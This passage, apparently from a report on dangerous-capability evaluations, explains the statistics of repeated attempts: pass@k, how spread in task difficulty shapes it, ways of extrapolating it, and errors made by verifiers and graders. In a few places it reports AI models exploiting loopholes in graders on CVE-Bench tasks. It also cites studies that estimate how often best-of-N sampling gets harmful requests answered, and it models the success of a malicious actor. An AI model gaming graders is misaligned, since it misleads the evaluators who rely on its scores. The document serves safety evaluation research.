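Assuming that all tasks are equally hard can greatly overstate how much repeated attempts help. In an example from Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had a 27% success rate, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Using the measured success rate for each problem gives only 61%. Extra attempts help little on the 44 of the 128 problems that the model almost never solves, or on the many that it solves easily.

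A cyber benchmark shows the same effect with only two attempts per task. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran the coding agent Codex (a newer product with the same name as the early model) twice on 104 web-security challenges. It solved 70 challenges (67%) each time. If all the challenges were equally hard, the two passes together should have solved about 93. They solved 81, including 59 that the agent solved both times. On the second pass, the agent solved only 11 of the 34 challenges it had missed on the first (32%), because the challenges left unsolved after each attempt are harder on average than the set before it.

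A spread of difficulties also changes how many tasks an evaluator needs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* splits the uncertainty in an average success rate into two parts. With M tasks and n attempts at each, the variance of the average is:

(τ² + w/n) / M

Here τ² measures how much the true success rates differ between tasks, and w measures how much the result of a single attempt varies by chance. More attempts shrink only the term containing w.

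Suppose a test has 50 tasks with an average success rate of 30%, and the tasks' true success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points. One attempt per task gives a standard error of 6.5 points. Ten attempts per task reduce it to 4.5, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 4.2. These figures apply when the 50 tasks are a random sample and the evaluator wants to estimate the average success rate for the wider class of tasks. If the evaluator only wants the average for those 50 tasks, enough attempts remove nearly all the uncertainty. "The Last Ones" is a single task, so AISI can't use it to measure how success varies from one network to another, however many attempts it makes. More attempts also can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

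### Why growth slows to a power law

If every task has the same success rate, the share of unsolved tasks shrinks by a constant factor with each attempt and is soon close to zero. Researchers usually see a slower decline. In many experiments, the unsolved share follows a power law, shrinking by a constant factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold.

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, give a short derivation. Let P(p) describe how the success rates are spread over the tasks. The unsolved share after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over that spread:

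1 − pass@k = ∫ (1 − p)^k P(p) dp

When k is large, (1 − p)^k is close to zero unless p is roughly 1/k or smaller, so only the hardest tasks contribute. If the spread near zero has the form P(p) ≈ c p^(α−1), the integral becomes:

1 − pass@k ≈ c Γ(α) k^(−α)

Γ(α) is a constant that depends only on α. The exponent α describes how the tasks' success probabilities are distributed near zero. If α is below 1, P(p) keeps rising as p approaches zero, so the test has many nearly impossible tasks and success grows slowly with more attempts. Meir and colleagues cite earlier work that found this case more common across several models and datasets.

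The table compares two invented tests, each with an average success rate of 2% per attempt. In the first, every task has a rate of exactly 2%. In the second, the rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with α = 0.2, and about 43% of the tasks have a rate below 0.1%.

| Attempts per task | All tasks at 2% | Widely spread rates, average 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
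| 10 | 18% | 13% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 61% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 75% |

The figures are shares of tasks with at least one success. An evaluator who made one attempt per task could not tell these two tests apart, and the totals would still look similar after ten attempts. After a hundred attempts, they differ by a factor of more than two. In the second test, each tenfold increase in attempts eventually reduces the share of unsolved tasks by about 37%, so that share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

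When α is below 1, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen task is infinite, because a few nearly impossible tasks dominate the average. Someone who works on each task until it is solved will eventually get stuck. Meir and colleagues show that it is better to attempt each task once, drop the solved ones, and repeat with the rest.

The evaluator therefore has to ask whether the actor in the threat model needs one particular target or would accept any of several. In the second test above, 50 attempts at one randomly chosen task have a 31% chance of at least one success, while one attempt at each of 50 different tasks has a 64% chance. Pass@k averaged over tasks describes an actor who needs one particular target, and it can understate what an actor who would accept any of several could achieve.

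### Extrapolating to more attempts

The most common way to extend a pass@k curve is to plot it with both axes logarithmic, fit a straight line and extend the line to larger k. Kazdan and colleagues explain why this works badly with limited data. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, but the fitting method treats them as independent. Some points are also much noisier than others. Real data may not follow a power law at all, and even when they do, the law may appear only at values of k far larger than those tested. In their experiments, the fitted lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

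They fit the spread of difficulties directly. Their model assumes that the success rates of the tasks follow a beta distribution with two parameters, α and β, and that each task's successes come from independent attempts at its own fixed rate. The combination is called a beta-binomial model. The fitting procedure finds the values of α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. The forecast for k attempts is then:

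pass@k = 1 − [β/(α+β)] × [(β+1)/(α+β+1)] × … × [(β+k−1)/(α+β+k−1)]

Each factor is the chance that one more attempt fails. After j failures on a task, the expected chance of success on the next attempt is α/(α+β+j), which falls as j grows. In the second test in the table above, α is 0.2 and β is 9.8, so the first attempt at a task succeeds 2% of the time, but after 90 failures the chance is 0.2%. Under a model in which all tasks are equally hard, it would still be 2%.

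Kazdan and colleagues checked their forecasts against datasets with 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, covering programming contests, mathematics and harmful requests. They forecast pass@k for k up to 1,000 using at most about 100 attempts per problem. The beta-binomial forecasts came closest to the true values across models and datasets.

They also made more attempts at harder tasks, because very hard tasks determine the curve at large k. Each new attempt goes to one of the tasks with the fewest successes so far. This clearly helped on some simulated data, but they say its contribution is hard to isolate on the real data.

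Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Using 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests, they forecast the share of requests that a model would comply with at least once in 1,000 attempts. Across twelve combinations of method, model and grader, their beta-binomial forecasts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method of putting each request's observed success rate into the formula. The obvious method fails because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets a forecast of zero for any number of attempts, though its true success rate may be one in 300. In one case, the true result was 92.6%, the obvious method predicted 77.2%, and theirs predicted 89.4%.

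Their preferred version starts from the measured pass@n and uses the model only for the growth after that:

pass@N ≈ 1 − (1 − pass@n) × (n/N)^α

If 100 attempts solve 60% of tasks and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%. To get a confidence interval, they put the upper and lower limits for α into the same formula. Limits of 0.2 and 0.4 would give an interval from 75% to 84%. This interval is probably too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about the 60% and about whether the formula has the right form.

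Feng and colleagues also found that rankings can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Of two ways of making requests, the one with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher rate by the fifteenth. The same could happen with two AI models, so a company that compares them at pass@1 could wrongly conclude that the one with the lower score is safer.

Iyengar also uses a beta-binomial model, but his forecasts of whether a correct attempt exists were no better than those from a fitted power law. His method did better when an imperfect verifier held success below the pass@k curve. Kazdan and colleagues themselves suggest that power-law fitting might do better when an evaluator can draw many more samples.

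Kazdan and colleagues make two assumptions that matter in a dangerous-capability evaluation. The first is that attempts are fresh and have a fixed success rate, and they explicitly exclude methods in which the AI model learns from its failures. The second is that every task's success rate is above zero. A beta-binomial model therefore predicts that enough attempts will solve every task, including tasks that the AI model can't do at all. Iyengar sometimes allows for a group of tasks with a rate of exactly zero. Evaluators can't determine the size of that group from the data, because a task with a rate of one in a million will almost always show no successes in 100 attempts, just like a task with a rate of zero.

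### Forecasting rare behaviours over many queries

A company that serves millions of people receives many different queries, and one of them may produce a harmful answer that never appeared in a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict this risk from the test queries.

They start with the probability that a given query produces the behaviour of interest, which they call its elicitation probability. Two queries that both looked safe in a test may have probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion. Small probabilities add up. If 100,000 queries each have a chance of one in 100,000, the chance that at least one produces the behaviour is 63%. Often, though, most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method concentrates on those:

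1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the test.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, and extend it to the share that matches the planned number of queries. For 100,000 queries, that is one in 100,000.
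5. Convert the score at that point back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a large sample follow one of three standard distributions, and Jones and colleagues argue that the Gumbel distribution fits here.

They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. The first method's forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were better than its average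 error suggests, with 86% within a factor of ten.

The direction of the errors also matters, since an underestimate can lead a company to release a model it should have held back. The Gumbel method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time. When Jones and colleagues used the Gumbel method to choose between two models for generating test queries, it tended to overestimate, and by more for longer-range forecasts. Overestimates are safer, but an error by a factor of 50 in either direction is too large for a threshold that depends on whether a risk is 1% or 10%.

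They also predicted the chance that at least one query in a large group would produce the target output. For forecasts from as few as 1,000 queries up to 500,000, the average error was a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. Across all their experiments, the forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, because checking them against a real deployment with billions of queries would have cost too much.

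In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without generating anything. But real harmful answers can take many forms. In a smaller test, the researchers generated 100 to 500 answers to each query and looked for a keyword. The forecasting method still worked fairly well, correctly predicting 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

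The method also assumes that later queries resemble the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study users who change their approach after seeing what the model does, as a determined actor would. The method is expensive for long agent tasks, because measuring an elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes at least a hundred runs of the same task. AISI paid $10 per run for its longest capture-the-flag attempts. At that price, a hundred runs of each of 1,000 tasks would cost a million dollars.

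## What happens when the user's verifier makes mistakes?

Pass@k gives an actor's chance of success only if the actor has a perfect verifier. Real tests and judges accept some wrong attempts and reject some correct ones. Wrong acceptances matter most when the model rarely succeeds. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, there are 99 wrong attempts the verifier could accept for every correct one.

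### Verified success for one task

Take a single task, and let p be the probability that an attempt is correct. The verifier accepts a correct attempt with probability t, the true-accept rate, and a wrong attempt with probability f, the false-accept rate. For each attempt, define:

- a = tp, the chance that the attempt is correct and the verifier accepts it
- s = tp + f(1 − p), the chance that the verifier accepts the attempt, correct or not

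Suppose the actor makes up to N independent attempts and uses the first one that the verifier accepts. To end up with a correct attempt on try j, the actor needs the verifier to reject the first j − 1 attempts, which has probability (1 − s)^(j−1), and then to accept a correct one, which has probability a. Adding these chances for j = 1 to N gives:

verified success = a + a(1 − s) + … + a(1 − s)^(N−1) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

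Iyengar proves that the same formula holds for an actor who makes all N attempts and picks at random among the accepted ones. The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt. The factor a/s is the precision, meaning the share of accepted attempts that are correct. As N grows, the first factor approaches 1 but precision doesn't change, so verified success can never exceed a/s.

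Suppose p is 1%, t is 90% and f is 2%. In 10,000 attempts, the model produces 100 correct ones. The verifier accepts 90 of these and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 90 of the 288 accepted attempts are correct, so the ceiling is 31%.

| Attempts | pass@k | Verified success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 30% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 31% |

With ten attempts, the verifier's mistakes reduce the actor's chance of success very little, because the verifier usually hasn't accepted a wrong answer yet. With a hundred attempts, the mistakes halve that chance, and the next 900 attempts raise it by about one and a half percentage points.

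The mistakes also make the search look easier than it is. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same ceiling and shows that the first acceptance takes 1/s attempts on average. That is 35 attempts here, compared with 100 for an actor with a perfect verifier, but the attempt that the imperfect verifier accepts is usually wrong.

A verifier's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its ceiling. The example verifier judges 98% of attempts correctly, but its ceiling is 31%. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) relates a verifier's benefit to t − f, a standard measure of test quality called Youden's index. In the notation used here, the most an actor can gain over a single unchecked attempt is p(1 − p)(t − f)/s. The example verifier's ceiling is low even though its t − f is 88 points, which looks excellent.

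The odds that an accepted attempt is correct, which determine the ceiling, are the odds before checking, p/(1 − p), multiplied by t/f. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the verifier multiplies them by 45. With the same verifier, the ceiling would be 83% on a task that the model solves 10% of the time and 4% on a task that it solves 0.1% of the time. To get a 90% ceiling on the 1% task, the actor would need a verifier that accepts only about one in a thousand wrong attempts.

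### Actors who can act more than once

The ceiling applies only when the actor can act on just one selected attempt, not when they can act on every accepted one. A hundred attempts at the 1% task produce about 2.9 accepted ones on average, and the chance that at least one of them is correct is 60%, close to the pass@100 of 63%. Most accepted attempts would still fail, and the actor would need about 3.2 real-world tries for each success.

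For such an actor, even a verifier with a low ceiling can be very valuable. At the earlier prices of $4 per attempt and $400 per laboratory test, testing every attempt at the 1% task would cost $40,400 per success. If the actor can first screen the attempts for free with the example verifier, a success takes 111 attempts and 3.2 laboratory tests, which together cost about $1,700.

Some actors fall between these two cases because they can fail a few times before someone stops them. Suppose the actor can make as many model attempts as necessary, and each real-world failure has a probability d of ending the campaign. The chance of eventual success is then 82% if d is 10%, 48% if d is 50%, and 31% if the first failure always ends the campaign. An evaluator who uses a/s as the limit on what an actor can achieve therefore assumes that the actor can't continue after one failure. That may be reasonable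 for a closely watched network, but not for work that the actor does in private.

### The ceiling varies between tasks

The formula describes one task, so putting average error rates into it can give a very misleading answer for a whole test. Suppose a verifier's false-accept rate averages 2% because it accepts no wrong attempts on 90% of tasks and 20% of wrong attempts on the other 10%. If p is 1% and t is 90% on every task, the ceiling is 100% on the first group and 4% on the second. The average ceiling is then 90%, whereas putting the average false-accept rate into the formula gives 31%.

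Real tests can be this uneven. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs written for programming-contest problems, using the public tests as the verifier and the full set of tests to determine which were correct. On most problems the public tests accepted no wrong programs, but on a few they accepted many. Letting the verifier's error rates vary by task also cut the average error of his forecasts for software-repair agents whose verifier was a language model, from 5.4 points to 2.7.

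An evaluator also needs a lot of data to estimate a low false-accept rate. Suppose the verifier in the example accepts 2 of 100 wrong attempts. The 95% interval for f runs from 0.2% to 7%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 11% to 79%. With 20 acceptances among 1,000 wrong attempts, the range narrows to between 23% and 42%. (This assumes that the evaluator knows which attempts are really wrong, which depends on the grader.)

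### What happened with weak software tests

In their 2024 experiment, Stroebl and colleagues used original tests as the verifier and hidden tests as the grader to measure the ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval (164 problems by Chen and colleagues) and MBPP. Their models included GPT-4o, the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, and Cohere's Command models. They collected 50 solutions per task on MBPP and at least 200 on HumanEval, where they collected 1,000 for Command Light because it so often produced no solution that passed.

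One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also cut off the decimals, and the original tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed the tests. For some of them, a solution that passed was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked solution from GPT-4o. Resampling can't raise these models to GPT-4o's pass@1, however many samples they draw. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of accepted solutions were correct.

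Stroebl and colleagues then tested how many attempts are worth making when a wrong solution does harm. An accepted solution earned 1 point if it was correct and lost between 0 and 8 points, depending on the scenario, if it was wrong. Finding no acceptable solution scored 0, and making more attempts did not itself lower the score. The best limit on attempts was often below ten. When a wrong solution lost 4 points, the best limit was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison. When the loss was large enough, it was best to make no attempts.

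This limit arises because easy tasks usually pass the tests early, so later attempts are mostly at hard tasks. If all tasks were equally difficult, every attempt would have the same chances, and if the first were worth making, so would the hundredth. In a simplified model with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and the AI model solves them on 87% of attempts. The rest are hard, and it solves them on 13% of attempts. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, a solution that passes on the first attempt is wrong 16% of the time. If the first passing solution comes on the second attempt, it is wrong 42% of the time. On the third, it is wrong 58% of the time, because by then the task is almost certainly a hard one. If a wrong solution loses as much as a correct one gains, the actor should stop after two attempts.

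*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern for mathematics. When human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had accepted, they found a larger share of wrong ones where the model had needed more attempts. Language models doing the same check underestimated the problem. If a dangerous-capability test produces its only success after hundreds of rejections, a person should examine that attempt closely.

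The low attempt limits in the coding experiment don't justify stopping a dangerous-capability evaluation at ten attempts. The best limit depends on how much the actor loses from a wrong attempt, and Stroebl and colleagues offer no evidence of how large that loss is in real use. If the actor loses nothing, extra attempts can't reduce the expected reward. The best limit was also much higher for the Code Llama and Command families than for some other models, and the researchers could not explain why.

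### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of accepted solutions that are wrong (1 − a/s), while Iyengar uses it to mean the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts (f). As models improved, the first rate fell and the second rose.

Iyengar measured f for 17 models on HumanEval, again using the original tests as the verifier. It ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and ranking the models by f gave almost the same order as ranking them by single-attempt success. He describes this as a replication of the earlier result, but it concerns a different quantity, so the two findings can both be true. Suppose Vicuna-7B solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-4o solves it 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct solution. With Iyengar's values for f, 12% of Vicuna-7B's accepted solutions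 are wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's.

f probably rises with model strength because a strong model's wrong programs may fail only on unusual inputs, while a weak model's tend to fail on almost any input. This is a problem for an actor who needs a strong model to do something at the edge of its ability. If the model succeeds 1% of the time and 31% of its wrong attempts pass, the ceiling is only 3%, even if the verifier accepts every correct attempt.

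For verifiers that give a score, Iyengar found that the increase came from calibration. He compared the wrong answers of two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using 19 reward models, which are models trained to score answers. With a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's. When he adjusted the passing score so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still did. A pass-or-fail test has no passing score to adjust. With either kind of verifier, an evaluator has to measure error rates again for each new model.

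### Why more judges may not help

An actor with an unreliable judge might ask several judges and follow the majority. If their mistakes were independent, three judges, each with the error rates in the first example, would by majority accept 97% of correct attempts and 0.12% of wrong ones. This would raise the ceiling on the 1% task from 31% to 89%.

Real judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar analysed verdicts from eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote will accept these answers almost every time.

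Extra judges can even lower the ceiling. Let T_k and F_k be the shares of correct and wrong attempts that a majority of k judges accepts, for an odd number k. Since the ceiling depends on the ratio of these two rates, k judges give a lower ceiling than one exactly when:

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

The vote lowers the ceiling only if it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers are each accepted by three-quarters of the judges, and the other 40% are each accepted by one judge in twenty. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while a large panel accepts 60%. Suppose every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers, so the panel also accepts 90%. If 40% of attempts are correct, the ceiling falls from 56% with a single judge to 50% with the panel.

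The same panel would help if the judges were less certain about correct answers. If each correct answer persuades 60% of the judges, a single judge accepts 60% of correct answers, but a large panel accepts all of them. The panel raises the ceiling from 46% to 53%, even though it also accepts more wrong answers.

On MATH-500, using nine judges instead of one chosen at random increased the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of correct answers by 3%, pooled across all problems. This meets the condition, but the harm was tiny. The ceiling fell on 61% of problems but hardly changed on average, and measured success changed by −0.3 to +0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine judges helped. They accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones, which added 4.8 points to verified success with 64 attempts. An evaluator therefore has to test a panel on the kind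 of task being evaluated.

Asking the same judge repeatedly usually adds even less, because averaging removes the random variation in its verdicts but leaves its systematic mistakes. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), using 16 evaluations instead of one raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. *FUSE* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation for an earlier finding that five calls to a strong verifier typically did no better than one. An actor would probably gain more from a different kind of check, such as running a program that the judge has only read.

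### Choosing the highest score

When a verifier gives scores, the actor can accept the first attempt above a chosen threshold, or make N attempts and take the one with the highest score. Dorner and colleagues compare these two rules using the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the true-accept rate against the false-accept rate as the threshold changes. Under fairly weak assumptions, the threshold rule gives better results for the same average number of attempts. As the budget grows and the threshold becomes stricter, both rules approach the same limit:

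rp / (rp + 1 − p)

Here r is the slope of the ROC curve at its starting point, where the threshold is so strict that the verifier accepts almost nothing. It is how many times more likely a correct attempt is than a wrong one to score at the very top of the scale. If r is 45 and p is 1%, the limit is 31%, as in the first example. If some correct attempts score higher than any wrong attempt can, the limit is 100%.

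Choosing the attempt with the highest score can also make success less likely as the number of attempts grows. This happens if a rare kind of wrong attempt gets the verifier's highest scores, because a larger batch is more likely to contain one.

Results from small budgets aren't enough to predict success with large ones. Success with a few attempts depends on how well the verifier judges ordinary attempts, while success with thousands depends on how well it judges the very few with the highest scores. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the verifier, the same results at small budgets are compatible with eventual success rates near 0% and near 100%. In their experiments, two verifiers gave almost the same accuracy on a mathematics question at small budgets but diverged at larger ones. An evaluator therefore can't simply extend a curve of verified success the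 way researchers extend pass@k, and needs to know how often the highest-scoring attempts are correct.

The best selection rule depends on the task. Iyengar compared judges with Weaver, a system that combines the scores of many weak verifiers. Taking the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86–93% success on MATH-500, against about 81% with judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call. An evaluator who tries only one rule may therefore underestimate an actor who would try several on practice tasks and keep the best.

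Majority voting is a kind of highest-score selection in which an answer's score is the number of times it appears. If the model's most common answer is wrong, more attempts only make majority voting more certain to choose it. This explains why Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 43% by majority vote but had a pass@k of 98%. On most of the mathematics problems, the right answer appeared among the attempts but wasn't the most common one.

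*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), whose recorded attempts Iyengar used for this comparison, found that both majority voting and reward models stopped improving after several hundred attempts. When tests could check the answers automatically, more attempts kept raising the success rate. On a set of software-repair tasks, one model's success rate rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

### What false rejections cost

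A verifier that rejects some correct attempts but never accepts wrong ones mainly slows the actor down. With f = 0, verified success is 1 − (1 − tp)^N, so an actor whose verifier rejects half of all correct attempts needs about twice as many attempts to reach the same success rate. If the verifier also accepts wrong attempts, false rejections also lower the ceiling. In the first example, cutting t from 90% to 45% lowers the ceiling from 31% to 19%.

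When an agent has only one attempt, each false rejection turns a success into a failure. Iyengar found that an agent's one attempt at a software-repair task was correct 32.5% of the time. When a language model checked the attempt and the agent submitted nothing after a rejection, the success rate fell to 25.1%.

A stricter threshold usually accepts fewer wrong attempts but rejects more correct ones, and whether this is worthwhile depends on the budget. The table compares the verifier from the first example with a stricter setting that accepts 50% of correct attempts and 0.2% of wrong ones, again for a task with a 1% success rate.

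| Attempts | Lenient (t = 90%, f = 2%) | Strict (t = 50%, f = 0.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 5% |
| 30 | 18% | 14% |
| 100 | 30% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 72% |

On the software-repair tasks, Iyengar's planning method, which sets the threshold using a small set of labelled attempts, also led to stricter verification as the number of attempts increased: no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. An evaluator who allows more attempts but keeps the threshold fixed may therefore underestimate an actor who would also make the threshold stricter.

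False rejections are most serious when the verifier rejects every correct attempt at a task, for example because a test checks for the wrong output. Then t is zero, and no number of attempts will help. Stroebl and colleagues mention this possibility but are unsure whether it is a problem in practice. They could not have observed it in their experiments, because they assumed a verifier that never rejects a correct solution.

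## What happens when the evaluator's grading makes mistakes?

A grader can make the same two kinds of mistake as a user's verifier, but its mistakes change only the reported score, not what the actor can achieve. When the grader accepts wrong attempts, the score is too high, and extra attempts can raise it further.

Suppose a model can't do any task in a test, and the grader wrongly accepts 1% of its attempts. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is 1 − 0.99^k. The model's reported pass@10 is about 10%, and its pass@100 is about 63%. The table shows the reported scores of such a model for several false-accept rates.

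| False-accept rate | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A grader that is good enough for a single-attempt test can be useless for a test with a hundred attempts. To keep the false pass@100 below 10%, the grader must accept no more than about one in a thousand wrong attempts.

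### Random errors and fixed flaws

The figures in the table are for a grader that gives every wrong attempt the same small chance of passing. This may be roughly true of a model judge that occasionally misreads a long answer. Other errors come from a fixed flaw in one task. If one task in a test of 100 has a broken grader that accepts anything, the average false-accept rate is again 1%, but a model that can't do any of the tasks scores 1% at every k, because extra attempts only pass the same broken task.

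The pattern of passes can help distinguish the two cases. With 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks, both graders produce about 100 false passes. These are spread over about 63 tasks if the errors are independent, but the broken grader puts them all on one task. However, 100 passes in 100 attempts also look like real mastery, and running the model again would seem to confirm it. If the broken task is the hardest in the test, or the only one, the error could determine the evaluation's result.

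Many grading flaws are always present in a task, but a model may need several attempts to find them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old test logs for such flaws. On its version of CVE-Bench, a set of 15 tasks in which a model must exploit a specified software vulnerability, several tasks had loopholes that more than one model found. If a model finds a loophole on 5% of its attempts, it has a 5% chance of passing that task with one attempt and about a 99% chance with a hundred. Extra attempts then raise the overall score until the model has passed every flawed task.

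The share of flawed tasks can be large. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit by Rajan of two sets of software-repair tasks, in which the tests for 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted a wrong solution. These percentages count tasks with gaps in their tests, so they are of little use for estimating how often a model's wrong attempts would pass.

For capture-the-flag challenges, fixed flaws are probably the main concern because flags are hard to guess. In CAISI's analysis of one benchmark, all 14 models tried to guess a flag at least once, and none succeeded.

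### Correcting the pass rate

If an evaluator knows how often the grader errs, a simple formula can correct the pass rate of a single attempt. Let t and f now be the grader's true-accept and false-accept rates, p the true success rate, and q the observed pass rate. As with a verifier, the accepted attempts include both correct and wrong ones:

q = tp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

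Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, and points out that the same grader can overstate low success rates and understate high ones. With t = 90% and f = 1%, the two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is about 9%. When the true rate is lower, as it is for rare capabilities, the observed rate is too high.

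The correction has to come before the conversion to pass@k, because t and f are error rates for a single attempt. The model that never succeeds has an observed pass rate of 1%. Correcting that rate first gives p = 0 and a pass@100 of 0%, which is right. Converting it first gives a pass@100 of 63%, and applying the formula then raises this to 70%, even further from the true value.

Pass@k is an average over tasks, but correcting each task separately before averaging works badly when successes are rare. Suppose a model never succeeds, and the evaluator runs 100 attempts at each task with f = 1%. About 37% of tasks will have no false passes, and 26% will have two or more. The formula gives a negative rate for the first group and a positive rate for the second. Because the evaluator has to round the negative rates up to zero, they can't offset the positive ones, and the model's pass@100 comes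 out at about 20%. A better option is to include the grader's errors in the beta-binomial model of task difficulty, so that each attempt passes with probability tp + f(1 − p), and fit all the tasks together.

### Uncertainty about the grader

The evaluator has to estimate t and f by testing the grader on attempts whose correctness is already known. The resulting uncertainty carries through to p. In the notation used here, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as:

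[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

Here n is the number of attempts in the evaluation, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of known wrong and known correct attempts used to test the grader. When p is small, errors in f matter a great deal, but errors in t hardly matter because the last term is close to zero.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 attempts pass, and the grader accepted 5 of 500 known wrong attempts and 45 of 50 known correct ones. The formula gives p = 1.1%. About 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about f, the rate at which the grader accepts wrong attempts. The 95% interval for p that Lee and colleagues recommend, which adjusts for small samples, runs from 0% to 2.1%. Even if all tasks are equally hard, pass@100 could be anything from 0% to 88%. With 5,000 known wrong attempts and the same error rate, the range for pass@100 would narrow to between 50% and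 80%.

Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten attempts known to be correct and about ten known to be wrong, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining checks between the two kinds. For a rare capability, nearly all of the remaining checks should go to wrong attempts.

### When the correction fails

The formula gives a negative success rate if q is below f. If 40 of 10,000 attempts pass and f is estimated at 1%, the result is −0.7%. Lee and colleagues replace negative values with zero, but here that would hide the fact that the estimate of f must be wrong for these attempts. A false-accept rate of 1% should have produced about 100 passes even if the model never succeeded, and chance rarely moves that number by more than 20.

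The correction also becomes unreliable when t and f are nearly equal, meaning that the grader accepts correct and wrong attempts about equally often. Halving t − f roughly quadruples the variance of the corrected estimate. At t = f the formula divides by zero, and no other formula can recover the success rate from the grader's verdicts.

A deeper problem is that the correction assumes the grader's errors depend only on whether an attempt is correct. If so, an evaluator can measure t and f once and reuse them for other models, and Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the mix of correct and wrong attempts changes. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the assumption can fail badly. On biology questions, t − f for one judge was 0.38 when it graded answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison,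 using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in favour of the worse model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a similar problem in training, where a correction failed even with the true error rates because the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes.

When error rates differ between tasks, correcting with an average rate can fail even for a single model. In the test with one broken task out of 100, the average f is 1%. Every attempt at the broken task passes, so correcting its result with this average still gives a success rate of at least 100%. The evaluator has to find the broken task and repair or remove it.

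### Correct attempts that the grader rejects

As with a verifier, occasional false rejections by the grader matter little when there are many attempts. A grader that randomly rejects 10% of correct attempts lowers pass@100 on the 2% task from 87% to 84%. For an evaluator trying to rule out a capability, the most serious grading error may be a test that rejects every correct attempt at a task, because zero successes in a thousand attempts looks like strong evidence that the model can't do the task.

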